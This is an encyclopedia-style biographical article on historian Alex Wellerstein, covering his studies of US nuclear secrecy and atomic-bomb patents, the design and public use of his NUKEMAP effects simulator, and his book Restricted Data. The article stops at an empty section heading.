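# Alex Wellerstein: career, nuclear history and place in AI policy discussions

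## Training and first research at Berkeley and Harvard, 1999–2011

Alex Wellerstein is an American historian of science who studies nuclear weapons and the secrecy around them. He is an associate professor at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, and his most visited work is NUKEMAP, a website that maps the effects of a nuclear explosion. His name may come up in AI policy discussions because people who worry about AI have looked to nuclear history for precedents. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace (2014) questioned him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI, about physicists who tried to prepare for the bomb before it existed. According to his curriculum vitae, he spoke on secrecy and the control of science at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. In his early research, which had nothing to do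 with AI, he studied how a government tries to control a technology by controlling who owns it and who may know how it works.

### The law of nuclear secrets

Nuclear weapons information in the US is secret by default, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, which the revised Act of 1954 kept. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to make energy, except what the government has expressly released. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme after the war, could remove facts from the category but could not enlarge it. Restricted Data is separate from the grades of secrecy, so a document that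 contains it can also be Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

Under the born-secret doctrine, the words "all data" are read to mean that everything in the field is secret until the government releases it. A bomb design is therefore secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified page. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and it became illegal to circulate his work. No court has settled whether the doctrine violates the constitutional protection of free speech. The one case that came close, in 1979, ended without a ruling.

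Wellerstein came to this subject from two neighbouring fields. Historians of science study how people gained their knowledge of nature, and which institutions, instruments and funding made that possible. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) examine how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. A weapons designer asks whether a nuclear secret would help somebody build a bomb, while a historian or an STS scholar is more likely to ask who decided that it would, what they feared, and what laws and offices they created because of that fear.

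### Two theses at Berkeley

Wellerstein studied at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1999 to 2002 and earned a history degree with an emphasis on the history of science. His bachelor's thesis was *Compulsory Sterilization in California, 1909–1950*. Under state laws, American institutions sterilized more than 65,000 mentally ill and developmentally disabled patients between 1907 and the early 1960s, and California performed almost a third of the operations. Historians had mostly explained the sterilizations through the ideology of eugenics, whose supporters wanted to use the science of heredity to reduce the number of people they deemed unfit. These historians had concentrated on the movement's prominent advocates.

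Wellerstein looked instead at how the legal and bureaucratic arrangements of the state mental hospitals shaped what they did. He argued that this could explain things the history of ideas could not, such as the fall in California's sterilization rate to almost nothing in the early 1950s, which had no obvious cause. He later returned to the subject, and published a chapter on it in 2011 in *Reframing Rights*, edited by the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff.

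His honours thesis of autumn 2002, *Berkeley and the Bomb*, turned to nuclear weapons and the University of California. The university was a natural place to start because Ernest Lawrence had invented the Calutron there, a machine that separates the uranium needed for a bomb from ordinary uranium, and Glenn Seaborg's team had worked out the basic chemistry of plutonium. Both subjects came up again in Wellerstein's work on patents, where he again read administrative files for answers that the famous figures had not recorded.

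### The Harvard dissertation

He began a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard in 2004 and completed it in October 2010. His committee consisted of Peter Galison, with whom he studied the modern physical sciences; Jasanoff, who examined him in science, politics and STS; Mario Biagioli; and David Kaiser of MIT, who taught the history of physics. Wellerstein also worked as a researcher on *Secrecy*, a documentary by Galison and Robb Moss that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in 2008.

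The dissertation, *Knowledge and the Bomb: Nuclear Secrecy in the United States, 1939–2008*, covers the period from the discovery of fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, to the time of writing. In it, Wellerstein examines how, and whether, restricting information came to seem a way of guarding against war, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism. The American Council of Learned Societies helped fund the final year of work, and the abstract that ACLS (2009) published contains the main claim, that ideas about the effectiveness of secrecy are "historically contingent, not technologically determined". In other words, people created the American system of secrecy under particular pressures and might have created a different one, since the physics of the bomb did not dictate it.

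In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and abroad not to publish on nuclear chain reactions. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot did not, and published. Szilard's campaign failed in its immediate aim, but it led to a system for screening physics papers before publication. Control over secrecy then passed gradually from individual scientists to the journals, then to civilian wartime agencies, and by 1943 to the Army. Wellerstein told Grace that the scientists and officials who set up the earlier controls thought those controls were temporary, and that even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

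Many of the people who knew the bomb best favoured international control of it and, on Wellerstein's account, gave up the idea only when relations with the Soviet Union soured. This suggests that permanent secrecy resulted from politics rather than the nature of the bomb, since these people would probably have noticed if the bomb itself required it. A critic could reply that a hostile rival was always likely to appear and lead to lasting secrecy, so there was less choice than there seemed to be in 1945.

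In one of the talks he gave while writing the dissertation, Wellerstein discussed the committee that wrote the first guide to what the government should declassify. It was set up three months after the bombings of Japan and led by the Caltech physicist Richard Tolman. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, so scientists who had built the bomb also advised on what information about it to release.

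Another talk concerned a small Michigan firm that tried in the early 1970s to patent and promote laser fusion, a proposed source of energy. The AEC objected that its weapons laboratories had been secretly developing the same technology for nearly a decade. More seriously, the work centered on the design of the hydrogen bomb, the government's most famous secret. The state, the company and the scientists each had their own kind of secrecy, and these conflicted in ways that a simple contrast between openness and secrecy does little to explain.

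### Patents on the atomic bomb

Wellerstein's first major article began with a newspaper clipping. According to *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* (2008), a radio story by NPR's David Kestenbaum, Wellerstein had read a 1960s report in which the physicist Philip Morrison mentioned a patent on the atomic bomb. He could not tell whether Morrison meant it literally, so he telephoned to ask. Morrison said that there was a patent and that he had signed over his rights for a dollar, which he was never paid.

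A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works, but the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, worked hard to keep its research secret. Wellerstein (2008), in *Patenting the bomb*, an article in the history of science journal *Isis*, explains why the project's managers filed for patents anyway.

American officials were first worried about other people's claims, because Joliot and his colleagues in France had applied for American patents on the production of nuclear energy. *70 years ago* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a letter of March 1942 in which Vannevar Bush, the head of the wartime research office then in charge of atomic work, asked to discuss the French applications with the Commissioner of Patents. The French claims prompted Bush to set up a patent censorship programme. Wellerstein wrote about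 its censor, William Shurcliff, in a shorter companion piece, *Inside the Atomic Patent Office* (2008).

The project's own scientists could also cause trouble. Szilard, who invented the first nuclear reactor with Enrico Fermi, tried to use his patent rights to gain more influence over how General Leslie Groves and others ran the project. Groves told him to sign the rights away or leave, and Szilard signed.

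Bush and Groves, with President Roosevelt's support, wanted the government to own the whole field. A First World War statute let them do this quietly, because it allowed the Commissioner of Patents to declare certain applications secret in an emergency. The project's lawyers could file an application, and the Patent Office would stamp it secret and lock it in a vault without examining it. If the government later declassified the contents, the office would examine the application and grant the patent, and the patent's term would begin only then.

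A patent division under Captain Robert Lavender did the work. By 1947, its officers had reviewed more than 8,500 technical reports and 6,300 notebooks. According to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, a web page that accompanies the articles, the work produced reports on over 5,600 inventions and some 2,100 patent applications. These fell into 493 subject classes and covered everything from raw ore to the finished weapon.

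The government did not automatically own the results of the plutonium research by Seaborg's team, because the team had done most of the fundamental work before it came under a government contract. The inventors and the University of California wanted the patents, and Bush wanted them badly. Settling the matter took a decade, and the AEC awarded the inventors $100,000 each.

The patent programme also broke the Manhattan Project's own security rules. Managers divided information so that few people saw the whole, and used code names such as "copper" for plutonium, but the patent applications described the same things in language that any engineer could understand. The programme also leaked information to outsiders who filed on related subjects. They received a note saying that their application was now secret, which was a good sign that the government cared about the subject. A spy could have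 sent in applications to find out which topics mattered, though apparently none did.

Wellerstein concludes that the patents were an improvised attempt at legal control. In 1942 there was no Atomic Energy Act and no category of Restricted Data. Lawyers already understood patents, which conferred a monopoly and which the government could keep secret under existing law. He accepts that patents now look inadequate, if not unnecessary, for controlling such a weapon. But the project's managers took them seriously in their postwar plans and sought to control the bomb through ownership as well as secrecy. A history of the project that treats secrecy as the only instrument therefore leaves out much of what they were trying to do.

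Wellerstein told Kestenbaum that, as far as he could tell, the patents had basically no effect on the course of history, and that he expected to give them a page or two in his thesis. In a 2010 lecture in Munich, he made a larger claim. He argued that the wartime patent programme led Congress to go further and ban private ownership of patents on the bomb, and that it had a hidden influence on later debates about patenting the results of federal research. The two statements are compatible if the patents affected the law but not the weapons, though the second needs more evidence than the first.

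The ban left traces in the patents. An application of January 1946 describes a pressure switch as suited to any bomb dropped from the air. Wellerstein identified it as the barometric switch of the first atomic bombs, partly because the cable harness in the drawings matches theirs. The description had to be general because the Atomic Energy Act forbade patents on anything useful only in atomic weapons. The Patent Office granted the patent in 1967. Another application, for a chemical process connected with uranium enrichment, was filed on September 24, 1945 and granted in July 2004. Wellerstein estimates that at least 500 of the wartime patents have been issued this way.

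### How the hydrogen bomb "secret" became ordinary

In his second article of 2008, Wellerstein examined how the most famous secret of the Cold War lost its importance. The "secret" is the Teller–Ulam design, the arrangement that makes nuclear fusion work in a hydrogen bomb, named after the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to print Howard Morland's account of the design, which he had compiled from unclassified sources. The Carter administration went to court to stop publication, but the case never produced a ruling on the born-secret doctrine. The government's argument collapsed after six months, and the magazine printed the article unaltered. Morland calls it "essentially an anti-nuclear diatribe" and says that many people still wrongly remember it as building instructions.

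Later the design appeared on the internet and in children's textbooks. Wellerstein argues in *From classified to commonplace* (2008) that this reflects changing attitudes to state secrecy. He also argues that a secret depends on an imagined threat, because officials need some picture of the enemy before they can say which facts would help that enemy.

His talk at Cornell in 2010 suggests how that picture changed. In the early Cold War the enemy was a rival state with its own laboratories. By the 1970s officials and their critics were arguing about terrorists, who might manage a crude fission bomb, and about whether it was better to guard information or to guard the uranium and plutonium. Keeping the workings of a hydrogen bomb secret matters much less against that kind of enemy. The article is only six pages long and reads more as a sketch of this idea than a proof. The government had also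 lost control of the information, which gave officials good reason to decide that it was not so important.

### Websites, a federal timeline and the Kennedy School

Wellerstein built websites while he was a student, and he put some of his historical work online before publishing any in a journal. In 2004 Berkeley's Office for History of Science and Technology commissioned *Oppenheimer: A Life*, an online exhibit for the centenary of the physicist who led the Los Alamos laboratory. It won a *Scientific American* web award in the biography category. He then researched and wrote an exhibit on the history of MIT's physics department, which was installed in a kiosk in 2007 and also put online.

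In the academic year 2007–2008 he held a graduate fellowship at the US Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work, and built an interactive database of the department's history from 1939 to 2008. The department distributed it to staff in November 2008 and planned a public web version, but Wellerstein (2016) still listed that version as delayed by "classification review and other impressive amounts of bureaucracy".

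After the doctorate he spent 2010–2011 as a research fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, in the Project on Managing the Atom and the International Security Program, and taught a course on science in the Cold War at Harvard in the spring. His colleagues in the fellowship worked on current policy, and his talks that year leaned towards it. In March 2011, a few months after WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables, he told an audience that large leaks were probably here to stay, but that the government's power to punish them would probably grow too, so secrecy would change form rather than decline.

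In a Kennedy School seminar in October 2010, Wellerstein framed his dissertation's subject for a policy audience. He described secrecy as "at its heart a form of regulation", applied by government to dangerous knowledge, and said the rules for nuclear secrets were quite different from those for military or diplomatic secrets. He asked why that separate system arose and why officials found it so hard to define and enforce. He called the seminar "Restricted Data", after the legal category, and reused the name for the blog he started in November 2011 and the book that grew out of the dissertation.

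## The American Institute of Physics, the blog and NUKEMAP, from 2011

From 2011 to 2014 Wellerstein held a postdoctoral post as Associate Historian in the Center for History of Physics at the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a professional organization for physicists in College Park, Maryland. His curriculum vitae lists his duties as helping to develop exhibit content and adding to the institute's collection of oral histories (recorded interviews). He did little teaching in these years and worked on turning his dissertation into a book. He also ran a new blog and built NUKEMAP, which the institute supported as part of his job.

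### The blog

The blog's full title is *Restricted Data: The Nuclear Secrecy Blog*. In a passage that Peter Lobner quotes, Wellerstein says that the legal term "Restricted Data" stands for the strangeness of nuclear secrecy, "a baroque and often contradictory system of knowledge control". More than a third of the posts concern the Manhattan Project, and the largest category, Redactions, has 117 posts. One of them, *Death of a patent clerk* (Wellerstein, 2013), returns to the subject of the wartime patents. The *Post archives* listed about 306 posts by December 2026, but only 30 from after mid-2018. He now writes more often on a second blog, *Doomsday Machines*.

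*The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein, 2026), a late post, illustrates his method. It starts with a text that historians had used for fifty years. In October 1949, a month after the first Soviet atomic test became known, the AEC asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The advisers, under Oppenheimer, recommended against it. The physicist Herbert York printed their report in a 1976 book, with asterisks where censors had cut words.

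Wellerstein wanted to know what the missing words were. He also suspected a copying error, because the advisers seemed to ask for plutonium production twice in the same list. He found the text for three of the four gaps in a 1995 work by Chuck Hansen, but could not access Hansen's sources. The fourth was in a January 1950 transcript of a senator reading the report aloud to a closed session of a congressional committee. The transcript listed a polonium plant in place of the second plutonium plant, which made more sense, since the bombs of the time used polonium to start the chain reaction. But the senator could have misread the word or the typist misheard it, so Wellerstein wanted an original.

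His own archive photographs did not include one. Then he remembered that Seaborg, who sat on the committee, had published diaries that reproduced documents. Wellerstein knew the diaries from the Berkeley history of science office where he had started working as a freshman in 1999. The 1949 volume was online and contained Seaborg's copy of the report, which had the same cuts as York's version. The recovered words fitted the blank spaces.

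One recovered phrase gives the advisers' estimate that each Super might need several hundred grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen made in reactors. For every gram of tritium they made, the reactors would make 70 to 80 fewer grams of plutonium. By Wellerstein's arithmetic, making 100 grams of tritium would mean about three fewer ordinary atomic bombs. Later estimates reached 5 kilograms, which would have meant about 160 fewer bombs when the whole American stockpile was around 169. The advisers had therefore understated one of their own arguments against the project. The advisers' figure still depends on Hansen's transcription, and the phrase's fit in the gap is only moderate evidence that it is the right one.

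In *Q&A*, an interview for AIP's history newsletter (Thomas, 2026), Wellerstein described the habit behind this work. He tries to check every primary source against what other historians have quoted from it, because he finds that many works of the 1980s and 1990s "just get cited and re-cited" without anyone checking.

### Building NUKEMAP

Wellerstein gave two accounts of NUKEMAP's origin to the journalist Charlie Warzel in *A Science Historian's Decade-Old Nuclear War Simulator is, Unfortunately, Having a Revival* (2022). In the one he said made him look smart, he recognized that people find it hard to picture the size of a nuclear explosion. In the "real story", he had made a clumsy version in 2004 from screenshots of an early map website, and by 2012 he had a blog that needed content. While drawing circles on maps for another project, he noticed that what had been hard in 2004 was now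 trivial.

That other project was TARGETMAP, meant to show which cities appeared in historical war plans. He also drew on a classroom exercise in which he showed students what the Nagasaki bomb would do to central Boston, where Harvard would come off fairly well, and then showed them the first hydrogen bomb setting houses on fire as far away as Concord. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Presenting NUKEMAP* that this always drew a horrified gasp. He wrote NUKEMAP over a few days and posted it on February 3, 2012. He dropped his original name for it, "Alex's Nuclear Effects Calculator", after a colleague called it unsexy.

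The first version of NUKEMAP used equations from Carey Sublette's online *Nuclear Weapons FAQ*. It drew circles for the fireball, two levels of blast, a dangerous dose of radiation and severe burns. Ten days later the British press found it, and at the peak more than 100,000 people visited in one day. Wellerstein's servers cost him $5 a month and stayed up only because the calculations ran on each visitor's computer.

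NUKEMAP2, a major upgrade, went live on July 18, 2013, with new effects code and the addition of fallout and casualties. A companion, NUKEMAP3D, drew mushroom clouds in Google Earth. Wellerstein (2013), in *The NUKEMAPs are here*, traces the idea for NUKEMAP3D to a question from *The Atlantic* about a photograph of the Hiroshima cloud. He realized he had no sense of how high 20,000 feet was, so he placed a plain column of that height over modern Hiroshima. Its size stunned him, even though he looked at pictures of mushroom clouds almost every day. The launch went less smoothly than the first NUKEMAP's. The population database was slow, and then the hosting company decided the site was too popular for its "unlimited bandwidth" plan, so he had to move everything to a new server.

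Google withdrew the software that NUKEMAP3D needed, and in 2018 it changed its prices, which would have raised Wellerstein's costs tenfold. He moved to another supplier, and later to maps he hosts himself.

### From yield to circles

A user chooses a place, a yield and the height of the explosion. For fallout, the user can also set the wind and the fission fraction, the share of the energy that comes from splitting atoms rather than fusing them. The program converts these settings into distances and draws them on the map. According to Wellerstein's *Frequently Asked Questions about the NUKEMAP*, most of the equations for the immediate effects come from a public 1963 AEC report on a slide rule for calculating bomb damage. He derived others by fitting curves to graphs in the 1977 edition of *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the standard public handbook by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan.

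Blast is the most complicated of the immediate effects. The program measures it as overpressure, the pressure above normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi destroys most houses, while a missile bunker may withstand hundreds or thousands. When a bomb explodes in the air, the shock wave bounces off the ground and can merge with the part still travelling outwards. At the right height, this makes the 5 psi circle much larger than it would be for a burst on the ground. The program looks up the best height from the handbook's curves and fills in the values between them.

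Heat and immediate radiation are simpler to calculate. The program finds the sphere around the explosion within which people would suffer, say, third-degree burns or receive a dose of 500 rem, which kills at least half of those who get no medical care. It then finds where the sphere meets the ground.

Fallout needs a separate model because it depends on what the fireball sucks up. If the fireball touches the ground, it mixes with soil and debris, which soon fall back as radioactive dust. If it doesn't, most of the radioactive material comes down much later and is much weaker. NUKEMAP therefore draws fallout only for surface bursts, using a method that Carl Miller of the Stanford Research Institute published in 1963, based on American tests. Miller treated the plume as a mushroom cloud laid on its side and smeared out by the wind, with one part from the cloud and another from the stem. The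 contours show dose rates as if all the fallout had landed within an hour. They give the rough size of the contaminated area but don't account for the real weather at different heights. Wellerstein considers this an advantage because people are unlikely to mistake such neat shapes for a forecast.

To put Miller's equations into a web browser, Wellerstein had to photocopy an original at the National Library of Medicine, because the online copy was too blurred to read. In *Technologist-Historian* (Shell and Wellerstein, 2015), a published conversation with the historian Hanna Rose Shell, he recalls working from a report written for readers without computers, which included an instruction to draw a sensible curve by hand. A program cannot follow that instruction, so he had to write an algorithm for every point on the curve.

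### A worked example of blast scaling

A blast wave spreads through a volume, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. The distance at which the pressure drops to a given level therefore grows only with the cube root of the yield:

new radius = old radius × (new yield ÷ old yield)^(1/3)

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Security Literacy in a Post-Cold War Age* (2014), Wellerstein worked through an example in which a 2.3-megaton Soviet warhead explodes about 13,500 feet above Atlanta, the height that spreads 5 psi of pressure most widely. The 5 psi circle is 11 miles across, which gives a starting radius of 5.5 miles. A 15-kiloton bomb, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, has 1/153 of the yield. Dividing 5.5 miles by the cube root of 153, about 5.35, gives a radius of about 1.03 miles.

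A 1-megaton bomb releases about 67 times the energy of a 15-kiloton bomb but flattens only about 16 times the area. The radius grows with the cube root of the energy, so it is about 4.1 times as large and reaches 4.2 miles. The area grows with the square of the radius, from 3.3 to about 55 square miles. This comparison assumes that each bomb explodes at its own best height, about 2,500 feet for the smaller and 10,200 for the larger. Sixty-seven small bombs with no overlap between their circles would therefore flatten about four times the area that one large bomb of the same total energy would. A reader commenting on the launch post made a similar point about missiles that carry several warheads, and Wellerstein replied that users could set off more than one explosion.

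Heat does not follow the cube-root rule. In the Atlanta example, third-degree burns extend over 370 square miles, more than three times the area of the 5 psi circle.

### Counting casualties

To estimate deaths and injuries, NUKEMAP looks up how many people are within certain distances of the explosion. AIP bought Wellerstein the population database it uses, LandScan, which was developed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. LandScan divides the world into squares about a kilometre wide and gives the average number of people present in each over 24 hours, which Wellerstein thinks is often better than a census of where people sleep. NUKEMAP then applies death and injury rates from a 1973 civil defence manual, according to the blast pressure at each distance.

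The results depend heavily on where the bomb falls. The 2.3-megaton airburst over Atlanta kills an estimated 330,000 people. A 10-kiloton terrorist bomb, with less than a two-hundredth of the energy, kills 240,000 when it explodes on the ground in midtown Manhattan. The same Soviet warhead, exploding on the ground at an air base near Abilene, Texas, kills about 14,000 at once, but its fallout could reach the Dallas–Fort Worth area.

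These numbers are rough. The model uses blast as a proxy for all causes of death, so it leaves out deaths from fire and fallout, and it may miss many burn victims when the bomb is very large. It also ignores the shielding from tall buildings, so it could err in either direction. Wellerstein admits that it is not entirely clear what the official death rates were based on, and he tells users not to rely on the site for emergency planning. Business Insider's *This nuclear explosion simulator shows where radioactive fallout would go* quotes the site's warning that the figures are "evocative, not definitive".

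Wellerstein has been working on improvements to NUKEMAP. *NUKEMAP roadmap* (Wellerstein, 2026) lists casualty estimates that include fire and building density, a choice of fallout models, and an open-source library of the effects equations. The Ploughshares Fund has paid for much of the site's upkeep, and a Future of Life Institute grant has supported some of the new work.

### What people did with it

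Wellerstein analysed NUKEMAP's first three months of use in *So Long, Mom, I'm Off to Drop the Bomb*, a May 2012 article in WMD Junction named after a Tom Lehrer song. Between February 3 and May 1, 843,860 visitors set off 4,328,729 simulated explosions, about five each. The US was the target of 41 percent of the explosions and the source of 39 percent of visits. The two shares were also close for Britain, Canada, China, Russia, France and Germany. This is consistent with people mostly bombing their own countries, but does not prove it, because he had not recorded which country the user behind each explosion came from.

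NUKEMAP had only 44 visits from Iran, but users simulated about 29,800 explosions there, partly because Tehran was a preset target. North Korea had no recorded visitors and was not a preset target, but users bombed it about 6,000 times. Sweden's share of explosions was higher than its share of visits, probably because a Swedish blogger had shared an attack plan with about 40 bombs.

The most popular choice on NUKEMAP, at 19 percent, was the 100-megaton design of the Soviet "Tsar Bomba", which nobody ever exploded at full strength. Another 12 percent chose something even bigger, often to see what it would take to destroy a country or a continent. The Hiroshima bomb accounted for 6 percent. Wellerstein concluded that ease of use and freedom to experiment had made the site popular but less technically accurate, and he hoped that users had still received "some genuine education".

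Later data support the guess about home countries, at least for Americans. *NUKEMAP creator Alex Wellerstein puts nuclear risk on the radar* (Eaves, 2017), an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that the count had reached about 113 million explosions by May 2017. Wellerstein told Eaves that American users mostly bombed America. Japan came second, which he attributed to people recreating the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

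For the tenth anniversary in February 2022, *10 years of NUKEMAP* (Wellerstein, 2022) reported 48.8 million pageviews and about 220 million explosions. By then, the 100-megaton bomb made up 37 percent of the explosions. Traffic rose sharply a few weeks later, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Wellerstein's 2026 curriculum vitae gives the latest figure, more than 60 million pageviews.

### Objections and replies

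Many early users called NUKEMAP a game, and some people found it callous. Wellerstein had invited this in the launch post by praising the "adorable little atom" on the target marker and saying that it had never been easier to drop a hydrogen bomb on the Eiffel Tower. Three weeks later, in *NUKEMAP at One Two Three Four Five Six Seven Eight Nine Million*, Wellerstein (2012) admitted that he would have chosen his words more carefully if he had expected such an audience. He thought "toy" was a fairer word than "game". He also pointed to the long history of dark humour about the bomb and said he was trying to make its effects feel real.

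Eaves asked Wellerstein whether NUKEMAP might normalize nuclear war. He replied that people's reactions online were closer to "That would be horrible" than "That looks fine". He thinks the greater danger is believing that a single bomb would end the world, because people then treat nuclear war as a kind of religious apocalypse they can do nothing about. NUKEMAP shows them that most of a city's people might survive a terrorist bomb, though in terrible conditions. He also likes it when people use the site to settle arguments. When news reports in 2017 gave the yield of a large American conventional bomb as 11 kilotons or even 11 megatons, users showed how far this was from the real 11 tons.

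This defence is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting mostly of online comments, gasps in lecture halls and reports from teachers who already liked the site. None of that shows whether users remember what they learned or think differently about nuclear risk. Some early users also said the weapons were less powerful than they had expected.

Other critics questioned NUKEMAP's accuracy. The developer of HYDEsim, an older blast simulator, pointed out that the burn circle assumed clear weather, and that fog could cut its radius for a 100-kiloton bomb from just under three miles to just under one. Wellerstein answered that he had left out many such factors for simplicity, and that some would make the bomb more effective and others less, so "it evens out for educational purposes". That may be true across many scenarios, but it does not help someone who wants an estimate for a particular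 city in fog.

He has also had to answer the worry that the site could help terrorists or hostile states. He says that nuclear states already have better models, and that by the time a terrorist is choosing where to set off a bomb, it is too late to easily prevent a catastrophe. The site calculates a weapon's effects, which doesn't help anyone obtain one. This matters for any attempt to control information, because facts about what a weapon does are much less useful to an attacker than facts about how to make it.

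Wellerstein accepts almost entirely the criticism that the map shows the city from above, as a bomber crew or a missile targeter would see it, and leaves the victims invisible. He told Eaves that he would like people to be able to see a mushroom cloud from the street. In *the bombsight eye*, Read connects the site's popularity with an old American habit of imagining oneself under nuclear attack, which the geographer Derek Gregory discusses in the essay "Nuclear Narcissism".

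### MISSILEMAP, museum kiosks and virtual reality

In 2017 he released MISSILEMAP, which shows how far a missile can travel and how accurately it can hit. NUKEMAP doesn't address delivery, since its users can put any bomb anywhere, whether or not anyone could get it there. MISSILEMAP's description, which beSpacific quotes, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether North Korea's latest missile could reach their city. Both sites use declassified Cold War methods.

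Starting in 2018, he adapted NUKEMAP for museum touchscreens. The first installation was at the Intrepid Museum in New York, where he was guest curator of an exhibition about the submarine *Growler*. Museums in Denmark, Berlin and Madrid have also installed it.

The virtual-reality version, which he is making with Christopher Manzione, is meant to give the view from the ground. They showed a prototype in August 2019 and planned to finish the project in early 2024, but his 2026 curriculum vitae still lists it as in development.

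## Stevens Institute of Technology, two books and honours, 2014–2026

Wellerstein joined the Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey, as an assistant professor in 2014. He directed its programme in science and technology studies from 2020 to 2024 and became a tenured associate professor in 2021. He spent the 2025–2026 academic year on leave from Stevens as a visiting researcher in the Nuclear Knowledges programme at Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris. His 2026 curriculum vitae still lists him as an associate professor at Stevens.

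He wrote two books in these years, one about nuclear secrecy and the other about who has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

### *Restricted Data*, 2021

*Restricted Data: The History of Nuclear Secrecy in the United States* grew out of the dissertation. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) discussed the book with Wellerstein in *Roundtable Review 15-11*. In his reply, Wellerstein explained the book's model, in which people first need a reason for secrecy, and the reasons kept changing. In 1939 Szilard wanted to stop Nazi scientists from thinking about chain reactions. During the war, officials also wanted to stop Congress from finding out about the Manhattan Project and cancelling it. Later officials worried about the Soviet Union, and then about terrorists.

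People also need ways to put secrecy into practice, such as fences, code names and background checks. In 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the AEC, avoided writing down how many bombs the US had and told the president the number from memory. Finally, institutions keep these practices going after the people who invented them have left, which helps explain why a rule can stay in force after the reason for it is gone.

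Wartime secrecy was improvised at first. In 1942 a Cornell physicist who had to write "secret" by hand on every page of a long report added at the end, "we need a stamp". General Groves then built a system around compartmentalization, the rule that people should know only what their own job required. At Los Alamos the colour of a badge determined what its wearer could learn. In *Loose Talk*, an essay on the book, Shapin (2021) reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 percent of the project's workers knew before Hiroshima that they were making an atomic weapon. Groves later admitted that his censors had been better at keeping secrets from newspapers, allies and legislators than from spies. One of those spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviets a lot of information about the bomb's design.

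Days after Hiroshima, the government published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Smyth wrote mostly about physics because the engineering was more sensitive. Many readers concluded that the "secret" of the bomb lay in physics, so the report drew attention away from the parts the government most wanted to protect.

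After the war, American officials could try to control the bomb's materials or the knowledge of how to make it. A 1946 report by Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, favoured international control of materials, because thousands of tons of uranium ore are much harder to hide than a document. But negotiations with the Soviet Union failed, and Congress had meanwhile chosen to control knowledge by creating the legal category of Restricted Data. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, notes that this category might never have existed if Groves had not leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while a congressional committee was working on the law. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that about three people probably wrote the clause. This supports his view that the system could have turned out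 differently. But the Soviet bomb test of 1949 and Fuchs's arrest in 1950 might have led Congress to pass something similar a few years later.

Those two events also ended Lilienthal's hopes of loosening the rules. In 1950 the AEC had several thousand copies of *Scientific American* destroyed because of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. A physicist who knew Bethe, reviewing the book for Inference (2021), says Bethe was scrupulous about secrets and that the AEC objected to a man of his standing discussing the subject at all. Officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, cites experiments in which American scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their knowledge.

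The Eisenhower administration tried to separate dangerous knowledge about weapons from safe knowledge about nuclear power. It wanted American companies and friendly countries to build reactors, and the AEC released research that helped fill sixteen volumes after a 1955 conference in Geneva. But the same technology often served both purposes. A gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes, can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed centrifuges together. Abdul Qadeer Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch contractor and later supplied other countries through a black market.

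Political opposition to secrecy grew after the Vietnam War and Watergate. Some activists began treating secrecy itself as the abuse and set out to uncover nuclear secrets, an attitude Wellerstein calls "anti-secrecy".

### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, whose hydrogen bomb article the government tried to suppress in 1979, was one of these activists. He had little training in physics and no security clearance or access to secret files. He worked out the design by interviewing weapons scientists and reading public sources, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. Under the born-secret doctrine, it made no difference that he had not stolen a document or broken a promise of secrecy.

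When the Department of Energy learned of Morland's article, it had two bad options. Going to court would confirm that his drawings were roughly right, and doing nothing would let *The Progressive* print them. The editors wanted the government to censor the article because a public fight would draw attention to their cause. They got that fight when the department offered to remove the sensitive parts.

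The government's lawyers then had to argue that someone could create a secret by combining facts that were not secret, an idea called the mosaic theory. In the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, the historian Michael Falcone cites the legal scholar David Pozen's objection that nobody can disprove such a claim, since any harmless fact might be the missing piece. The lawyers also struggled to establish what was already public, and one admitted that "nobody could know, what was out there". The government soon abandoned the case.

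Another member of the roundtable, Jonathan Hunt, writes that an appeals court opinion in the case invalidated the concept of Restricted Data. This is wrong, because the case ended before any court settled the question. According to a review of the book by the Federation of American Scientists, the government last classified privately produced nuclear information in 2001. The *Progressive* case therefore showed that the doctrine is hard to enforce against someone determined to publish, but left it in place.

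### Research without a clearance

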